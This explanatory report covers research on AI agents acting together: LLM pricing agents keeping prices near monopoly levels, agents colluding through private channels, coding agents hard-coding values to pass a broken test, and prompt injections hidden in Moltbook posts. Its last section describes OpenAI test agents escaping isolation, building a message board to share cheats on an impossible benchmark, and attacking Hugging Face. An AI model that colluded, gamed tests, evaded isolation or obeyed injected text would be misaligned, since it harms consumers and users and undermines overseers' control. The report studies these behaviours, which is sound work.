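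They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of permitted prices. In about half the sessions with the usual settings, each program's behaviour was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average the programs lost only about 0.2 percent of profit through imperfect play. The evidence for real collusion in this simulated market is strong. The programs also return to high prices after someone disturbs them. That would be part of a test for whether they have an aim, but whether it is enough depends on what counts as an aim.

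It is much less clear that this would happen at real firms. At the middle of the range of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changed its price daily would wait over 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would wait almost 20 months, charging odd prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale remains an open issue. They chose programs that learn slowly and let them run as long as necessary because they wanted to know what the programs would eventually learn. Prices also began to rise well before learning was complete. But demand never changes in their main simulations, and in real markets it would rarely stay constant for that long.

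### German petrol stations

Field evidence is scarce because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Germany is a useful exception because petrol stations there have to disclose their prices, though they don't report their software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after learning software became widely available to stations in 2017. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a competition-law journal article with the same title.

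The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden lasting changes in four habits:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's price change
- how strongly its price responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software. Some stations may be in the wrong group, since a new manager could also start changing prices more often.

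A station might buy the software just when its local market was becoming more profitable, so a simple comparison of adopters with other stations would mislead. The researchers therefore looked at how many of a brand's stations had adopted. Headquarters may help stations pay for new technology, so a station whose brand is adopting widely is more likely to adopt for reasons that have little to do with its local market. Using only this variation in adoption, they estimated that adopting the software raised margins by about 15 percent. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time that also raised margins, such as its general pricing policy.

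The differences between markets are better evidence about competition than the average is. Adoption had a much stronger effect where a station had competitors nearby than where it had none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did. If the software only predicted demand better, a station should have gained from it even when its rival had not adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad found the same pattern with smaller increases, 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so a 40 percent increase on a margin of 10 cents a litre is 4 cents.

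After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but the programs need not have learned it. Anyone can write a rule to match every cut at once, and a rival that expects to win extra customers for only a few minutes has little reason to cut. The stations may also have used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Because the data contain prices but not programs, the study cannot distinguish learned coordination from a fast matching rule or a shared supplier. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

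Software suppliers say that most of their customers let the programs run without human intervention. A station manager who did check would find that margins had gone up, and would have little reason to switch the software off. The flash crash alarmed everybody who saw it, but a motorist who pays 4 cents too much cannot know what the price would otherwise have been.

### Language models as price-setters

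A language model needs no training period in the market where it will set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether such models would also keep prices high. They note that there was reason to doubt that firms would use older programs, because those programs learned slowly and competitors could exploit them.

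Fish and colleagues placed two agents in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues. The agents did not know the demand formula and could communicate only through prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the procedure. In each of 300 periods, the model, usually GPT-4, received the market history of the last 100 periods and the "plans and insights" it had written in the previous period. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated the plans and set a price. Both agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also warned against undermining profitability, and the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's could increase sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

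Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. They were higher with the version that included the warning about profitability, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. That version did not mention rivals' reactions or price wars, and a shop owner could easily write something like it without thinking of collusion. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when they gave the two firms different pricing agents.

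Because the agents wrote down their plans, the researchers could run a test that is impossible with human managers. Agents that set higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars, but they might have chosen the same prices without that concern. The researchers therefore returned a finished run to an earlier period and replaced an agent's plans with passages from other runs about the danger of a price war. When the agent chose again, it set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that concern about price wars in the plans affects the price, although nobody knows what in a model's training produces that concern.

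Fish and colleagues also found that an agent tended to charge less after its competitor had charged less, and more after its competitor had charged more, with the effect fading over several periods. They interpret this as reward and punishment, but the pattern alone is weak evidence for that, since bordeebook's program followed its rival's price perfectly without punishing it. The results from replacing the agents' plans are stronger evidence.

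Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the instructions that had produced the highest prices before, 16 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only one ended above the monopoly price. With the other version, only 6 runs ended above the competitive price, and the average was below it. Prices again depended on the wording, but they also depended on the model, so a regulator could not infer from the GPT-4 results what another company's agent would do. The company probably could not either.

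Firms have begun to use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, but these examples show only which firms now use generative AI for pricing. A real airline also faces more rivals and less predictable demand than the simulated firms, and may keep people in charge of the final price.

Agents can also avoid competing by means other than keeping prices high. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing how much of several goods to produce divided up the market, so that each could face less competition in its own part. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested models as sellers in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers, and found more collusion when the sellers could message one another. Sellers might also exploit the agents that do the buying. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes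 work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so the customer pays more even though the platform and sellers made no agreement.

### Colosseum and private channels

A private message between competing firms is suspicious because they are supposed to act separately. It is harder to say when cooperation becomes collusion among agents that work for the same organisation, since cooperating is part of their job. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied groups of such agents that scheduled meetings, divided up software jobs or arranged patient transfers between hospitals. Each group had a joint score to maximise. The researchers gave two agents in a group a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public one.

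To detect collusion in the agents' actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If the pair had less regret than the other agents, it had an advantage. A separate language model rated the messages for signs of collusion.

| Result with a private channel | No instruction to collude | Instructed to maximise the pair's own score |
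|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the message rating rose by at least 1 point out of 5 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues call the first column "unprompted collusion" and conclude that most models have a propensity for it. Results rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the channel made no difference and each result were as likely to rise as fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel. The message they print as an example of unprompted collusion resembles ordinary work planning. In it, one agent claims a task, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work.

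The results are more convincing for agents instructed to favour themselves, though their actions sometimes differed from what they said. Some pairs planned to collude but often did not act on their plans, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, pairs had more success when one member controlled shared resources, because other pairs had few ways to gain an advantage whatever they planned. An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore accuse some harmless agents and miss others that take an advantage without discussing it. Checking the private channel and verifying agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

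### Competition law without an agreement

Competition law has long targeted communication between competitors. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and a firm that charges a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same has not necessarily joined one. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break the competition laws of most countries, even if the programs then coordinate. Courts look for evidence that managers talked because high prices can also come from high costs or strong demand, and a court cannot directly observe how managers decided what to charge.

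US plaintiffs have had a better case where competitors use the same software. A supplier that collects data from every customer and advises each on price can act as the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to one another. By mid-2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits of this kind against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and would let it train on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old.

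Hotel guests in Las Vegas were less successful in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), where a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The court held that the hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not restrain trade. Sharing a supplier is therefore not enough by itself to violate antitrust law, at least in the western states the court covers.

Two states have since written rules for shared software. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with an algorithm that coordinates between owners. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business to adopt the price the method recommends. Neither law seems to apply to the situation that Calvano's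 and Fish's teams simulated, in which each firm has its own program and reacts to prices that anyone can see.

Some economists propose that authorities examine the pricing rules themselves. Clark and Ershov point out that a program's rule, unlike a manager's, can be read in its code, so an authority could ban rules that make collusion likely. A ban would work well against a rule that immediately matches every price cut. A Q-learning program has no such rule written in its code, only a table of several thousand numbers, and a language model has even less that an inspector could read. An authority could still test either one as Calvano and colleagues did, by simulating a price cut and seeing how the program responds. A test of a language model would have to use the company's exact instructions, because a few words made a large difference to GPT-4's results.

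Companies may be reluctant to share information about their pricing algorithms. One large law firm advises clients not to publish it, since regulators could treat it as a signal to competitors. This advice is sensible for each client, but it leaves everyone else knowing less about the software. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was speaking about whether a firm takes compliance seriously, not about whether pricing by two models that never communicated is illegal.

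Garra tried three remedies on his DeepSeek agents. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the overcharge. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay from its profit brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random pushed them even lower. These are small experiments with one model, but the order is plausible, because agents told to maximise profit have more reason to respond to lost profit than to a warning. But the deduction assumes that a court might award damages, and under present US law a court would first have to find an agreement between the firms.

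## AI agents left to talk to one another

Pricing agents can keep prices high even when they exchange only prices. Language models can also exchange words, and researchers have grouped them to see whether they develop habits that no single model has on its own. In the laboratory, researchers know what each agent read and who wrote its instructions, but outsiders could not be sure of either on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

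### The naming game

A convention is an arbitrary habit that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, tested whether language models would form one without anybody telling them to. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. One interaction goes like this:

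1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

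The instructions describe a game with a single partner. They do not mention that the partner keeps changing or that the agent belongs to a larger population, so an agent has a reason to match its partner but no reason to make the whole group agree.

The group still came to agree on one letter, although at first the agents' choices rarely matched and several letters were about equally popular. Three of the four models tested reached a shared letter by the fifteenth round of play across the population, and the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and groups that chose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

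Much of this behaviour can arise without a language model. In one test, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a failure. A letter with slightly more users therefore produces more matches and gains more users. A much simpler mathematical model, in which agents keep lists of words and discard the others once one succeeds, follows nearly the same curve. The convention is emergent because the researchers didn't tell the agents to agree as a group, but they did reward every match.

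### A preference that appears only in the group

Groups of agents settled on some letters far more often than others, so the letters were not interchangeable. When agents could use the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because a single agent with no memory already prefers A.

The choice between Q and M is more interesting. Out of 10,000 Llama-3.1-70B agents with no memory, 50.8 percent chose M, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups of these agents favoured M. Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to the third interaction:

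| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| Chose Q while its partner chose M | 95.1% |
| Chose M while its partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| Failed with Q, then failed with M | 54.9% |
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% |
| All likely histories before the third choice | 56.3% |

An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 84.8 percent of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. This difference makes M slightly more common, so agents that interact later have more of their successes with M, and the group ends up using it.

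A single agent can therefore show the bias, but not when its memory is empty. The table shows how individual agents respond to particular histories, and the group produces those histories. A company that tested its model only with fresh conversations would miss the bias, but could find it by giving one agent a mixed record. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement with reworded instructions and with random strings instead of letters, so the bias probably doesn't come from the model recognising a famous experiment.

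### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it. The researchers tested how firmly by adding agents that always chose the other letter, regardless of the points. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to convert everyone else. The share needed varied much more among the models. In a group of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, a single committed agent, or 2 percent of the population, was enough to overturn one convention. In Llama-2-70b-Chat groups, it could take 67 percent. Groups more readily gave up the letter they were less inclined towards, and Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned it even without committed agents.

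The lowest figure came from the Llama-3-70B agents, which remembered only three interactions instead of five, and a shorter memory presumably makes an old convention easier to forget. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and the choice of letter affected only the agents' points. Even so, the thresholds varied too widely to safely assume that a group of AI agents would have the human one. Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit these tipping points by inserting text that pushes agents towards a particular norm.

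### Whether a group is more than its members

Conventions make agents act alike, but many tasks need them to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game in which acting alike is a handicap. Each of ten agents names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see each other's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten always guess the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten. To reach a target of 205, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

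Riedl tested for coordination by measuring how much information the agents' current guesses provide about what happens next, and whether that information is available from single agents or only from combinations of them. For example, agents A and B might each choose high or low with equal probability, while an observer tries to predict whether the group's next result will be high or low. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

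| How the next result arises | Learned from A alone | Learned from B alone | Learned from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It follows A, and B chooses independently | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| A and B always choose alike, and it follows them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| It is high only when A and B choose differently | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the last row, knowing A's choice leaves the odds exactly even, and so does knowing B's, but knowing both settles the matter. In general, what two agents jointly reveal is the sum of four parts:

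I(A, B; T) = U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>B</sub> + R + S

Here T is what is being predicted, U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> are the information unique to each agent, R is the redundant information and S is the synergy. Riedl used the two agents' next guesses as T and calculated S for every pair in a group.

Another of Riedl's tests measures how well the whole group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each member's guess predicts it alone. If the current result predicted the next one perfectly, the three rows of the table would score 0, −1 and 1. The negative score is a drawback, because the test penalises agreement even when it is useful. He therefore ran several tests and compared the results with shuffled data.

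He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third kept the persona and added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Synergy was above the chance level in all three sets, but the evidence comes from pooling the groups. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The results therefore could not show that any particular group was coordinating.

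The instruction to think about the others had a clearer effect. Three agents' current guesses helped predict the group's next error only in groups given this instruction, and more of these groups had members with stable, different roles. But the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the stability seems to come from pairs of agents lining up with a common signal, not from anything more elaborate. As with the pricing agents, a few words in the instructions changed how the group behaved.

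Whether the change helped is less certain. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's finding that performance improves only when agents have both a common direction and complementary roles. His statistical analysis supports this, but the groups told to think about one another did not solve the game significantly more often than the others. Thinking about others can also backfire. Agents built on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

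Riedl cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. A lamp controlled by switches at the top and bottom of a staircase has the same synergy as the last row of the table, because knowing the position of only one switch does not help someone tell whether the lamp is on.

### How agents joined Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post and people may only watch. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Schlicht had an AI assistant build the site and wrote none of the code. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that runs a language model as a personal assistant.

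According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, a person starts the registration process by telling her agent to read a file of instructions. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link. She uses the link to claim the account by confirming her email address and posting a code on X. The agent can then post, comment and vote without a separate command for each action.

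*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes how OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more in the early weeks, in a cycle called the heartbeat. The agent reads Moltbook, may write something, and goes dormant again. One text file sets its personality, and another, supplied by Moltbook, suggests topics such as how it helped "your human" that day. An agent can therefore post while its owner sleeps, but on a subject the owner or the site has suggested.

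Schlicht also handed the moderator's job to his bot, Clawd Clawderberg. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, relaying NBC News, quotes him as saying that the bot welcomed newcomers, made announcements and deleted spam, and that he did none of it. This is the clearest case on the site of a machine taking over decisions that people usually make on a forum.

### Religions, manifestos and secret languages

Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and the shedding of shells. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* lists its five tenets, including that memory is sacred and that the heartbeat is prayer. One user said his agent had invented the faith, built its website and begun to preach while he slept. Other posts declared humanity obsolete or proposed a language that people could not read. In the most widely shared posts, agents noted that people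 were watching and suggested moving to private channels. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 each. The researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) later counted about 185,000 active agents.

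Moltbook had also left its database open to the public. Anyone who found it could take an agent's key and post under that agent's name, so a post from an agent's account did not prove that an agent had written it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most famous screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

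### Sorting posts by their timing

Ning Li tried to separate human-prompted posts from spontaneous ones using the heartbeat schedule. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 17.5 hours give about 1.7, though both sets average 4 hours. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

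By this measure, 15.3 percent of agents looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The figures cover the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of those in the data. Li then looked for the first post on each of the famous themes, and compared how common the theme was before and after the site shut down for 44 hours to deal with the security breach:

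| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Share before shutdown | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 17.2% | 4.4% |

None of the themes started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes "my human" to the site's own suggestions and most of the others to people. The declines are weak evidence for this, because every theme declined, and interest in a joke religion could fade in a week whether a person or an agent started it. The timing of an agent's posts is also an uncertain guide to who wrote them. An agent acting spontaneously can look irregular because its owner switches off the laptop at night, and a spammer's script can post at regular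 intervals.

The shutdown was supposed to validate the method, since agents needed new keys afterwards and attentive owners should have brought theirs back first. In the first six hours, 87.7 percent of the agents posting did have irregular timing. But the paper also reports a high share of autonomous agents over the first few days, which it attributes to these agents needing no manual reconfiguration and coming back before the human operators. Both patterns could occur at different times, but the two explanations contradict each other. Measures of promotional content and account ownership did not match the timing either. Li takes this to mean that they capture different things, but it also means that they don't confirm the method. The finding that people were heavily involved is probably right, because the open database, the mass registrations and the fake screenshots support it independently,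 but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The evidence for bulk manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of all comments in the first part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

Even if people planted the famous posts, agents might have picked up ideas from one another afterwards. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this by converting each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts have similar numbers. They made three comparisons:

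- They compared the earlier and later posts of each agent that had written at least ten. The posts changed little, and were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.
- They took a run of an agent's posts, for instance ten, and separated the best-rated 30 percent from the worst-rated. The agent's next posts were no closer to the well-rated ones than they would have been if the votes had been random.
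- They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on somebody else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

No agents stayed influential for long. When the researchers posted to ask who the important figures on Moltbook were, the agents did not agree and often relied on made-up references.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt the norms of their communities and enforce them on others. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise lists a shift towards content that wins votes among the risks researchers have found on the site.

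The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. An agent could imitate the format of posts in a community it is visiting without changing what it writes about over the following weeks. The test by Li and colleagues is stronger for including a baseline with shuffled votes, but it averages over many agents and could miss a minority that respond to votes. They also assume that no humans took part, which Ning Li's study gives good reason to doubt. An owner who sees that prophecies win votes may tell her agent to write more of them, and the agent would then appear to be responding to social rewards on its own.

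Other patterns on the site can also be interpreted in several ways. Garcia and colleagues found that a few agents and posts attracted most of the activity, as in human communities, but spam accounts would also produce this pattern. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that comments often set off activity by other agents within minutes or hours, but this does not show that the exchanges changed the agents. Most exchanges were very short. According to Ning Li, when one agent commented on another's post, the other agent reciprocated only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks.

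A randomised experiment avoids the problem of hidden owners. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed coding agents in teams with a scripted peer and gave them a broken test, which they could either repair or hide by writing in a fixed value. In 60 mixed teams, 60 percent of agents cheated when the peer was silent, 65 percent when it was honest and 71.7 percent when it admitted cheating. Because agents also cheated more with the honest peer than with the silent one, some of the difference may be noise. The peer had no effect on the three models that cheated most, and GPT agents never read its message because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. Two Claude Opus agents urged the cheating peer to tell its user. The experiment found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the real agents.

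### The alarmed and dismissive readings

The alarmed interpretation is that machines had begun to organise themselves and that people might soon be unable to follow what they were doing. In *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*, Charles and Gherman (2026) are more measured, expecting that social networks could gradually become systems through which AIs coordinate with each other. The naming game supports part of this worry, since agents can establish a shared norm without a leader, and a few agents that hold to a different norm can sometimes change it. Moltbook offers little support, because the religion and the manifestos apparently began with people and the agents rarely engaged with what the others wrote.

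Simon Willison, a computer scientist, dismissed the content as "complete slop" in which agents replayed science fiction from their training data. CNBC reported that people seemed to direct each post explicitly, and Karpathy soon called the site "a dumpster fire". Willison's and CNBC's explanations are not fully consistent, since a post dictated by a person is not a model replaying science fiction. CNBC's account also seems too sweeping, because the heartbeat lets agents post without a new command, and some evidently did.

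Both readings overstate how well Moltbook tests what agents can do together. In the naming game, an agent could see a record of recent encounters and lost points whenever it ignored its partner. Moltbook had no penalty for ignoring everyone. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce a society, and point to the lack of a shared memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents with a common task, or about the agents at OpenAI that set up their own message board in July 2026.

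There is better evidence for a more ordinary danger, which is that an agent might treat a stranger's text as a command. Ning Li cites a study by Norway's Simula Research Laboratory that found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content. Many of the agents also worked as personal assistants outside the site, so an instruction that an agent obeyed could reach its owner's files or accounts. This could happen even if the agents had no religion, plot or shared purpose.

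Moltbook's posts were public, so people could see what was happening there. They could also stop it, and when the site went offline for nearly two days, no agent prevented it. It was much harder to tell who was responsible for what the agents wrote.

### Moltbook since Meta bought it

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division. The site is still running. On 1 October it listed 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of which had a verified link to a person.

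Exame analysed 24,538 posts from the launch to that date. Ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the sampled posts between June and September, while the ten busiest during the viral phase wrote 6 percent. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the site's public limit is one every 30 minutes. Moltbook had more than 33,000 communities, but 80 percent of the recent posts were in the general one.

The subjects had also changed. References to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 percent of sampled posts, and talk of consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent. The figures for the religion are far higher than Ning Li's, probably because the two analyses used different keywords and samples, but both show a steep fall. Posts about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent, and posts about security and permissions rose from 6.8 to 13.8 percent. The most popular titles in September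 included complaints that an agent's queued actions can still run after somebody has withdrawn permission for them, and calls for approvals to expire.

These concerns about human oversight are sensible, but it is unclear who raised them. Exame found 651 comments that appeared to expose instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. The largest changes came from June onwards, months after the sale, and the data do not show that Meta caused them.

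Meta now plans a much larger network of agents. Finance.ua's *Meta хочет объединить миллиарды ИИ-агентов Muse в одну сеть* reports that in October Mark Zuckerberg told investors he wanted billions of people to use Muse, the company's personal assistant, and that their agents would work with one another. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created a Muse agent since early September, and over a quarter of users shopped with it. Unlike most accounts on Moltbook, these agents would have tasks to complete and a reason to take each other's messages into account. One Muse agent has already given a user's home address to a stranger, and Meta has not explained how the agents would cooperate or what data they would exchange.

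## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, the agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had a common task and good reason to answer one another. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

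The most detailed account of how the agents organised comes from researchers at METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and on records of about 1,300 agents' runs. The records include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. This text is good evidence of what an agent was responding to, though a model's stated reasons may not fully explain its actions.

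### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

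Many of the tasks had no solution because the specified flaw did not allow an attack. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent stops looking around once it solves its task. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

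About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a version of that model is available to the public.

### From a request for help to a board

The agents worked in separate environments but installed software from the same internal service, where some of them noticed traces of the others. Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible and left a message on this service asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote on finding the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents had opened another board about five hours earlier but used it much less.

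The investigators sorted what the agents sent from 7 to 13 July by patterns in the text, so the counts are approximate:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about 5 percent of this traffic was explicitly about who should do what. In most of the rest, agents told each other what they had found, usually about ways to cheat.

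### How the agents divided the work

Some agents happened to have the same task and formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. One such pairing, which shaped much of what followed, began on the morning of 9 July, when a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task introduced itself. The newcomer had a much larger budget (the amount of work an agent could do before its run ended), so PHASEONE10841 sent it all its notes. OpenAI redacted part of the newcomer's name, and Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big].

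PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

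PHASEONE[big] probably became a coordinator because it arrived early with good notes and plenty of time. Nobody had put it in charge. The group did not depend on it, since other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for shared items. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared item. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

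The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

Some of the board's conventions spread by copying, as in the naming game, but these had a practical use. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board never received anything in it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long, and other agents then began to copy it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, agents started to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent, however, seems to have acted on a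 signature without checking it.

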